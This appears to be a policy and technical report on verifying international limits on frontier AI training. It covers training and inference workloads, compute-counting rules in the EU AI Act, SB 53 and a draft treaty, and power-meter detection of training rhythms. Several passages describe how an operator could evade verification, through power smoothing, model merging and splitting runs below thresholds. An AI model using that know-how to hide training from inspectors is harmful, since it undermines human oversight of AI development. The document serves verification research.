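# Telling Frontier AI Training Apart from Inference and Other Permitted Computing

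## What the workloads are and what a verifier has to decide

An AI model that writes text or computer code consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training changes the weights to make the model perform better, while inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce answers. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit training, at least for the most capable ("frontier") models, and leave inference, scientific computing and small AI projects mostly unrestricted. Training and inference run on the same chips in the same buildings, so a verifier checking compliance has to work out from the outside which of them a given machine is doing.

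Verification proposals have mostly assumed that someone can tell frontier AI training apart from permitted computing, and researchers were late to test that assumption. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) noted in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that earlier work had distinguished AI from other computing only when nobody was trying to disguise their workloads. Most experiments with operators who try to disguise them date from 2026.

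### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle many times, with a new batch of text each time. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training language models with large groups of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips), divides the cycle into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs the batch through the model layer by layer, and at every position the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a number for how wrong they were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the weight update, or optimizer step, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

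People measure this computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. For each token, the forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four, so training takes roughly six. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of LLaMA-3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens of training text. Multiplying six by 70 billion by 15 trillion gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The update adds little arithmetic, but it requires the chip to read and rewrite the weights in memory, which helps an observer recognize training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current that a single chip draws and found that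 the update is what makes training stand out most.

Training also needs far more memory than inference because it must store a gradient for every weight and running statistics for the optimizer. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up 14 GB in the usual two-byte format, needs 112 GB to train, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory.

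### Why training chips exchange updates

On the textbook's assumptions about chip speed, a single chip would need nearly 900 years to train LLaMA-3 70B, so developers spread the work over many chips. The simplest scheme gives each chip its own copy of the model and a different slice of the batch. Because each chip processes different text, the copies have different gradients after the backward pass. If each chip updated its copy from its own gradients alone, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with thousands of poorly trained models. So the chips average their gradients over the network at every step and then all make the same change. Low-communication training relaxes this by letting groups of chips work alone for many steps. How much each chip sends depends on the number of weights and hardly at all on how much text it has just processed.

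In its LLaMA example, *How To Scale Your Model* splits a batch of 16 million tokens over about 18,800 of Google's AI chips and calculates that the run would take roughly 17 days. The cluster's power draw rises and falls throughout the run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes each iteration as a high-power stretch of computing followed by a low-power stretch of communication, with the cycle repeating about once a second.

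Some traffic between chips is unrelated to updates. A very large model may need several chips to hold a single copy, and those chips send intermediate results to one another during the forward pass, so this traffic occurs in inference as well as training.

### Inference and its two phases

Inference runs only the forward pass. It produces no gradients to average, so copies of a model serving different customers don't need to exchange data.

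Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. According to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), a chip in prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel, produces the first token of the answer and stores intermediate results. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it, and repeatedly reads the stored results. Prefill is limited by the chip's computing speed, and decode mostly by the speed of its memory. Models that reason at length before they answer spend a larger share of their time in decode, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), so a chip can be busy generating a long answer while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

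A verifier therefore can't expect all inference to look the same. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector of unfamiliar activity to the current a chip draws during decode alone, and it flagged every five-second window of prefill. Prefill is also the part of inference whose computation is most like training, because it runs a forward pass over many tokens at once.

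### Six kinds of job

In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text or other data. All later training is post-training, which includes fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update moves the weights towards what scored well. Synthetic data generation is inference, because a finished model is writing the data that developers will later train on. The durations below are rough because they depend heavily on the size of the model and the number of chips.

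| Job | Do weights change? | How much must chips communicate? | How long does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, all of them | Heavily, across the whole cluster, normally at every step | Weeks to months |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, or only a small added set | Heavily, but usually among far fewer chips | Hours to days |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, between long stretches of inference | Lightly while producing attempts, heavily while updating | Days to weeks |
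| Synthetic data generation | No | Lightly, among the chips that share one copy of the model | Any length; the work divides freely |
| Serving customers | No | Lightly, among the chips that share one copy of the model | Continuously, in requests of seconds to minutes |
| Scientific computing | Usually no model weights at all | From almost nothing to as heavily as pretraining | Minutes to weeks |

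A job counts as training if it changes the model's weights, which is also the hardest property for an outsider to observe. Communication and duration leave physical traces, but they correlate only loosely with weight changes. A tightly coupled physics simulation, for example, can load the network the way pretraining does. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft contrasted training, which runs in synchronized batches with high power spikes, with inference, which is interactive and leaves chips less busy. That contrast fits pretraining and serving customers, but it fits synthetic data generation much less well, because no customer is waiting and the operator can run the chips at full load.

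### Why stop one activity and allow the others

Switching the chips off would be the easiest rule to verify, since a chip that draws no power cannot train anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would reserve that option for emergencies, because AI systems may by then be creating a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. Otherwise, they would let chips continue any computing the agreement permits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from a draft agreement of this kind, under which inspectors would locate and monitor a large fraction of the world's AI chips. The agreement would allow inference on existing models and prohibit large-scale training.

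The case for singling out training is that large training runs have produced more capable models, whereas running an existing model does not change its weights, though more computing per answer can still improve its answers. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a pretraining run as a rough proxy for danger. They expect the proxy to become less reliable because post-training and inference may become larger sources of risk, and better algorithms will let smaller runs produce dangerous models. They use it anyway, largely because a limit on size looks more feasible, politically and technically, between governments that distrust each other.

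Computing depends on physical chips, which helps verifiers because outsiders can detect, count and withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the split of computing between training and inference among the things parties could verify now or in the near future. That seems optimistic when the operator is a hostile state. The same brief reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years of work to impossibility.

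### The two parties and the question

The operator runs the machines and may have something to hide. Usually the operator makes a declaration of the work the machines are doing, and the verifier, an outside party, has to test whether it is true. Kimpson and colleagues treat this as a statistical choice between the hypothesis that the facility is running the declared inference and the hypothesis that a training run has replaced it.

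The evasion a verifier should expect depends largely on who the operator is. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two kinds of operator. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company controls only the software on them, while an owner of the hardware could also send the verifier false readings unless something in the chip prevents it. Scher and Thiergart plan for a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. Such a government could easily afford to slow a training run by 20 percent to make it look like inference, so Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long.

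Rahman and Tajdari reduce the question to whether a monitored GPU is training a model. An agreement needs to know whether the machine is doing *regulated* training, which is a narrower question. A university group that fine-tunes a small model is training by any definition, and hardly anyone proposes to stop it. Detectors look at seconds or minutes of activity. In Kimpson's tests, a five-second window counts as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step. That shows the weights are changing, but not whether the step belongs to an afternoon's experiment or to a run that has occupied 20,000 chips since the spring. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to add up activity across machines and months, and also needs a legal definition of what to add.

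Adding up chip-hours can also help the verifier, because it does not have to determine what every chip is doing at every moment. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting approach in which the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The LLaMA run above would take seven to eight million chip-hours, so it would not fit within one million unexplained chip-hours on comparable chips.

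### Thresholds and error rates

A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule applies. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, set one at 10²⁶ FLOP and required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. Training LLaMA-3 70B took about a sixteenth of that amount. A run on the same 18,800 chips would need roughly nine months to reach the threshold. Because the threshold is set in total FLOP, twice as many equally efficient chips would reach it in half the time.

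A detector can miss training or flag permitted work by mistake, so it needs two scores. The detection rate is the share of training it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work it flags. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses telemetry, a chip's own readings of its power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of GPU, it had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

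Even with those figures, most alarms would be false if the forbidden activity were rare. If a verifier monitored 1,000 machines and ten were secretly training, the classifier would catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three in four alarms would be false. About 97% of alarms were correct in Rahman and Tajdari's own data, but 867 of the 1,404 runs recorded there were training. The 98.2% accuracy also depends on the proportion of training runs.

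The classifier outputs a probability that a machine is training, and the verifier has to choose the threshold at which to act. A lower threshold misses less training but raises more false alarms. A regulator looking for covert training would accept the extra false alarms and set it low, while a cloud company with paying customers would probably set it higher.

False alarms also accumulate over time. The facility-level method of Kimpson and colleagues detects at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power data at a 1% false-alarm rate, but that rate applies to each five-minute observation. With 288 observations a day, one honest site would trigger about three false alarms daily. Kimpson's single-chip monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the same pace across 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour,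 too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually. One way to reduce false alarms is to pool evidence over a longer period before raising one. Kimpson and colleagues do this over a day of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

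## Deciding what counts as a regulated training run

Whether an alarm is true or false depends on how an agreement defines the activity it limits. The simplest definition uses the distinction between training and inference: a regulated run is any computation that changes a model's weights and uses more than a set amount of FLOP. This works well for ordinary pretraining but less well for several techniques that developers already use, and people who have tried to write it into law have counted different things toward the threshold.

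### The weight-change test

Drafters like the test because a weight change is an event inside a machine, so nobody has to argue about the operator's intent. Weight changes also stand out most in a chip's current draw. A single phrase covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning while excluding the chips that answer customers' questions.

Quite different texts use changes to a model's weights, or parameters, in their definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a state bill the governor vetoed in 2024, defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by some other search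 or learning method. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want governments to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas developers know in advance roughly how much computing they will use.

The test determines which activities are training, but not how much computing to count toward a run. The existing texts differ mostly on the second question.

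### Hard cases

Adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, which alters the model's answers much as ordinary fine-tuning would. The chips still run every example forward through the whole model and pass the error back through it, so the FLOP count falls far less than the number of trained weights does. An operator could nonetheless argue that the model's weights never changed. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by defining parameters as whatever specifies how information passes through the network. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, also counts updates to a model whose weights are partly frozen.

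A training run is harder to define when the model keeps learning in use. Updating the weights from the model's conversations with customers is plainly training, but it has no start or finish, so there is no natural total of computation to compare with a threshold. Erben and colleagues expect continuous training to make the idea of a separate "training run" increasingly ambiguous. The forward passes are also hard to classify, because the same computation answers a customer and supplies material for the update. Erben and colleagues would count a computation as training if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Under that rule, the conversations that feed an update are training and the rest are inference, but an outsider could probably tell them apart only from the operator's records.

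Merging and compression change a model's weights without any further learning. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes around 10¹¹ operations for models the size of LLaMA-3 70B, compared with the 6.3 × 10²⁴ used to train one of them. Compression by quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Read literally, the weight-change test counts both as training runs, but this does no harm because they are far too small to reach any threshold. (Defining training as a change that improves the model's performance would exclude quantization.) Merging is a bigger problem because the merged model can have more training behind it than any single run. Two models trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would both fit under a limit of 10²⁴, but the merged model would have 1.8 × 10²⁴ behind it. A rule that covers only individual runs would miss this, because plain averaging involves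 no optimization.

A rule that adds the two totals overcounts instead. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two independently trained models does not raise capability in proportion to the combined computing, and that some developers routinely merge parallel branches of one training effort. Overcounting may be a nuisance under a reporting law, but it seems the less serious mistake for a treaty, because a developer can plan around a strict count, whereas nobody can easily undo a model that was permitted under a loose one.

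In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student's weights change, so the test applies, but the student's FLOP understate what it has gained. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. A student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then be about as capable as a model trained from scratch with 10²⁵. Counting the teacher's training FLOP toward the student's total would correct for this, but it would also classify every small student of a frontier model as a frontier model, including students that learned one narrow task.

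Memory, tools and longer reasoning raise capability without changing a model's weights. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing on each answer than is usually efficient can substitute for roughly 100 times more training. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference is comparable to 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure the trade-off. The weight-change test deliberately excludes these gains, and Scher and colleagues explicitly leave prompting out of their definitions because it alters no parameters. A later section takes up the policy question of whether a limit should cover inference anyway.

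### The EU AI Act

The EU applies its threshold to a model, so computing from several training runs can count toward the total. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computing used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks, but may continue training.

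According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*), "cumulative" computing covers what the developer uses before deployment on activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a counting method. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can impose fines from August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

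Under the guidelines, developers count the computing that goes directly into weight updates, plus the forward passes that generated any synthetic data they have not made public, including data they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the best ten. By the same reasoning, the computing used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning counts, since the attempts are private data that a model generated for training.

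Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a distillation teacher or a separate model that scores attempts. They may also leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other data online. A developer can therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model, whether before or after release, so a tenth round of fine-tuning is added to the same computing total as the first. The start of that run also serves as the starting date for a model that keeps learning in use. Counting work done after release does not fit perfectly with the recital, which refers to computing "prior to deployment".

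Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model already classed as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more FLOP on a larger model, so a fixed limit would penalize those who modify large models. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit.

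The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but neither company has to notify anyone under the guidelines, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used only 28% of the original compute. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower cut-off in their advice on the US executive order, which was unclear about fine-tuning. They would start counting at 15% of the original compute, because fine-tuning appears to improve a model's pretraining performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at 14.4% or more. The second company's work would count under their rule.

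### California's SB 53

California also regulates the model, but its threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies afterwards. Repeated runs therefore add up, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reads the law the same way in its explainer *California's SB 53*. Because the statute names reinforcement learning as a whole, the total most naturally includes the model's attempts as well as the updates, although the statute does not say so explicitly.

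The list does not mention generated data. A developer could argue that producing text with a finished model is not training, and a regulator could answer that the computing was part of the training run that used the text. The statute does not settle this question, but it is clearer about timing. A developer is covered once it has started a run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, even if the count is still below that number.

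Both laws rely on developers to calculate their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found no independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate, or that a developer has not avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. This is tolerable while exceeding a threshold mostly brings more disclosure and risk management, but much less so if it would violate a treaty.

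### A draft agreement between states

Scher and colleagues set far lower thresholds and would ban training above them. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of what pretraining LLaMA-3 70B took, and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate beforehand, then wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. At realistic speeds, 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is one reason the draft requires every larger group of chips to be in a monitored facility.

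The draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so a treaty can't take them back, but it can try to stop people from training them much further. The draft classes all training on a pre-agreement model as post-training so that developers can't relabel it as pretraining.

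Here the limit attaches to the run, and that changes the arithmetic. Nothing in the draft's articles on definitions and training limits adds one run to the next. A developer could pretrain a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, follow up with five post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each, and stay within every numerical limit with 1.35 × 10²⁴ in total. Inspectors would see all six runs and could refuse any of them, so the gap matters less than it first appears. It does mean that the ban depends on the inspectors' judgment at exactly the point where a fixed number was supposed to spare them an argument. (Splitting the work into pieces too small to report is a different problem, which belongs with split runs.)

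Reinforcement learning counts because the definition of a training run includes it by name. The definition covers a whole "computational process", so it probably includes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, though Scher and colleagues do not say so. Generated data is mentioned only in a separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models, and no clause counts the computation used to generate it toward a run's FLOP.

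The texts also count operations differently. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent number in the 16-bit format. Under this rule, switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's count, and 32-bit operations count for more than 16-bit ones.

### One project, counted several ways

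A hypothetical project spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²³ on generating synthetic training data. Generating attempts uses 80% of the reinforcement learning compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the weight updates use the remaining 0.6 × 10²³. The agreement sets a single limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Under a limit of 10²⁴? |
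|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 8.0 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning updates | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Pretraining, updates and synthetic data | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pretraining and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Everything | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model is the same in every row. Counting pretraining alone was a reasonable shortcut when later training used little computing. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a Meta model from 2024, took about 1% as much computing as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training made up around 20% of the total. In the example, reinforcement learning and synthetic data together make up 38%.

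The draft treaty gives yet another answer because it sets separate limits for pretraining and post-training. The pretraining stays under 10²⁴ and can go ahead with approval. If the attempts count, the reinforcement learning is three times the 10²³ limit for post-training, and the project is illegal. If only the updates count, it comes to 6 × 10²², and inspectors may approve it. But Scher and colleagues explain in the commentary that they meant the 10²³ limit for models older than the agreement. If it applied only to those, the limit for reinforcement learning on this new model would be 10²⁴, and the run would be within it at 3 × 10²³, even with the attempts included. A sentence or two in the definitions would settle whether attempts count and which limit applies.

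The EU's method counts the whole project, and 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations is only about an eighth of the European threshold. A project ten times larger would cross it, at 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the larger project's pretraining had used 6.5 × 10²⁴ instead of 8 × 10²⁴, the result would depend on whether the developer published its synthetic data. The total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵ if the developer kept the data private and 9.5 × 10²⁴ if it published them. The original project would have to be about a hundred times larger to cross California's threshold. At that size, pretraining would use 8 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold, and reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, however a court treated the generated data.

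Measurement error can be as large as these differences. A developer can estimate FLOP from its hardware (the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how busy they were) or from the model's weights and training tokens, as in the LLaMA-3 70B calculation. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In the example, a developer could honestly estimate pretraining at 8 × 10²³ FLOP with one method and 1.1 × 10²⁴ with the other, so even the narrowest count could fall on either side of the limit. They propose requiring both figures and taking the geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10²³. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that tolerance, neither estimate is clearly above or below the limit. A treaty would need to specify how to estimate FLOP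 as well as the limit itself.

The most important choice is whether to count the computing that generates training material. In the example, a rule that counts only pretraining and weight updates omits about a third of the project's computing, though a verifier might be tempted by such a rule because weight updates are easier to detect. The omitted share can be far larger. When Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, according to Erben and colleagues. Under a rule covering only the updates, less than 0.2% of that computing would have been counted.

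## Reading a data center's power and traffic from outside the machines

Every definition of training depends on what happens to a model's weights, which nobody can observe from outside a building. But an outsider can measure a site's size and location, the electricity it draws, the heat it gives off, and the data that passes in and out. A verifier can take all these measurements without relying on the operator's machines. Power draw is the most useful measurement because a large training run makes it rise and fall in a regular rhythm across the whole site.

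### What a site gives away

The biggest sites are hard to hide. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the OpenAI and Crusoe campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 gigawatts on about 1,100 acres, and a Meta campus in Louisiana with a planned 5 gigawatts. Location is a weak clue to what a site does. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference facilities are commonly near their users in cities, where less power is available. Developers often put training and inference in separate facilities, according to *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026), but they don't have to. Meta can use the 150-megawatt cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues,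 2026) for either.

Total power limits how many chips a data center can run. Meta's cluster has about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips and uses 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, so a similar site drawing 75 megawatts could not keep many more than 40,000 chips busy. (A later section covers how much hidden computing this limit rules out.) However, the verifier has to meter every source of power. The Abilene campus has permits for roughly 360 megawatts of gas turbines on its own land, and a meter on the grid connection would miss their output.

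Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the demand for cooling follows the average computing load. Meta plans for about 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical power in every 3 megawatts, but the real figure rises in summer and sometimes exceeds the plan. Cooling can therefore confirm that a hall is busy, but it responds too slowly and depends too much on the weather to show what kind of computing the hall is doing.

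Data traffic into and out of a site reveals little about whether it is training a model or serving one, because neither training within one site nor serving text needs much outside bandwidth. The chips in Meta's cluster exchange data over a dedicated internal network at 800 gigabits per second per chip, and the gradients of a training run travel on that network without leaving the site. The training text does come from outside, but at four bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used for LLaMA-3 70B come to about 60 terabytes, which a single 200-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver in 40 minutes. For inference, Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1-megawatt site that answers about 14,000 prompts per second. If each prompt and its answer together take 3 kilobytes, the traffic is about a third of a gigabit per second.

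The timing of traffic is more useful than its volume. If a site runs at full power for weeks and almost no data leaves it, it isn't serving customers, but it could be generating synthetic data or running a physics simulation rather than training a model. Training across several distant sites needs traffic between them, a case that belongs in the discussion of split runs.

### Why training pulses and serving follows the day

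Because the chips in a pretraining run normally wait for one another at every step, they all switch from computing to lower-power communication at the same time, and their dips in power add up at the electricity meter. The earlier LLaMA example has about 940,000 steps in 17 days, or one every 1.6 seconds. If one job runs on several campuses, the power draw of each campus rises and falls on the same schedule, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), so the dips add up across sites too.

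Servers that answer customers are not synchronized, so a burst of prefill on one coincides with a lull on another. Most of the variation in their power draw cancels out, leaving a slow curve that follows the number of people using the service. With a hundred times as many chips, the power swing of a synchronized training run grows a hundredfold, while the combined fluctuation of independent servers grows only about tenfold.

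Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured the power use of training and inference in Microsoft's data centers in 2023. Power in the training clusters changed by up to 37.5% of the available capacity within two seconds, compared with at most 9% for inference. Inference power rose and fell over the day but stayed fairly steady from one second to the next. According to Vercellino and colleagues' summary of the study, training peaks left about 3% of the capacity unused, versus about 21% for inference.

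Power draw swings more in newer clusters. Large clusters may now lose 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a training step, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes power equipment to soften these drops. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100 chips falling from full power to idle and back would cause a swing of about 67 megawatts at the grid connection.

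Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of up to 64 H100 chips ten times per second while fine-tuning a language model, and the fluctuations became more pronounced as they added machines. For serving, they ran a 70-billion-parameter model on one server with four chips. Its power draw levelled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, out of a possible 3.5, once it received 25 prompts per second. They used these measurements to simulate a year of operation at whole sites. At the simulated inference site, power rose after nine in the morning, fell after ten at night and was lower at weekends. This pattern flattened when the site was 80% utilized, because the servers were often saturated.

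The simulated training site also had a daily curve, since researchers submit more jobs during working hours. At 40% utilization, peak power was about twice the average at both sites. A daily curve therefore suggests that people are using the machines, but they may be training small models. A flat line is ambiguous too. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how large training runs keep thousands of chips near their rated power for days to months, but a fully booked inference site would do the same. The pattern of power draw over seconds distinguishes training from inference better than the daily pattern does.

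Power companies can already record that rhythm. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of grid-side recordings by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that included a data-center load cycling about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Measured swings range from one per second to one every few tens of seconds, depending on the model and the cluster, so "about once a second" is only a rough guide.

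### Smoothing for the grid

Swings of tens of megawatts can destabilize a power grid and damage equipment, so utilities have started to limit them. Southern Company, in the southeastern United States, caps the oscillating part of a site's demand at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, according to Cheerla. In the calculation for 100,000 H100 chips, the main component of the swing is about 25 megawatts, so the operator would have to smooth its power draw to connect under that cap.

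*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists three ways to smooth the power draw of AI training: software, smoothing features in the chips, and energy storage in the racks. Meta uses software that gives the chips filler work during pauses in training. Ardestani and colleagues report that this software slows training by less than 3% and that the pulses disappeared from the power draw of a very large training cluster. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) treats software as a useful first layer of smoothing because it needs no batteries.

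An honest company may smooth its data center's power draw for reasons other than hiding training, so a smooth power line does not prove whether the company is breaking the rules. If a battery does the smoothing, the verifier can put a meter between the battery and the chips, where power still rises and falls with the training steps, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with those steps. Software smoothing happens on the chips, so moving the meter closer does not recover this slow rhythm. A much faster probe on a single chip might still distinguish training from the filler computation that keeps power steady, but it would be less simple than a meter outside the machines.

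### Following a rhythm that wanders

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well a verifier could detect training with only such a meter. They had no recordings from a real facility with many chips, so they simulated some, starting from a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study grid stability. In the model, a training step takes two-thirds of a second to two seconds. Power is high for 55 to 80% of the step, then drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues let the step length drift over time, because a real run can only go as fast as its slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network link can change that pace for minutes or hours.

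The simulated site has one dominant job that accounts for 90% of the AI load, plus four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. In the honest version, inference replaces the dominant job and the small ones stay. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves. It treats token generation as noise spread over many frequencies, with occasional bursts of prefill. They deliberately made its fluctuations more powerful than those of training, but the fluctuations have no single rhythm.

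The obvious test looks for a sharp peak at one frequency. It caught 98% of runs with a perfectly regular rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4. The alternative is a tracking method used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second slices and measures how strongly the power oscillates in each slice at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Each frequency gets a score L, the logarithm of its strength relative to the slice's median.

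The tracker then looks for the best path through the slices, choosing one frequency *k* in each slice *j*. The final score is the largest possible value of

(1/36) × [Σ L(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|],

so a path collects the scores of the frequencies it passes through and loses one point for every step it moves to a neighboring frequency. A training rhythm drifts slowly, and a path can follow it cheaply. Noise is strong at one frequency in one slice and at another in the next, and the penalties cancel most of what a path could gain by jumping between them. In one example, inference scored 0.73. The alarm level was 0.91, which Kimpson and colleagues set so that about 1% of simulated honest observations exceed it.

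At that level, the tracker detected every run that drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second. A benchmark test given the exact statistics of both kinds of workload detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points against an operator who isn't trying to hide the run.

A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings per second and average each over at most half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading per second. It fell to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second, because averaging a one-second cycle over one second blends its high and low phases into nearly the same number every time. A meter that also filters out fast variations before sampling needs about 3.4 readings per second. Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also reduce detection, which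 dropped to between 45 and 63% when the equipment suppressed nearly all of the power swing close to the training rhythm.

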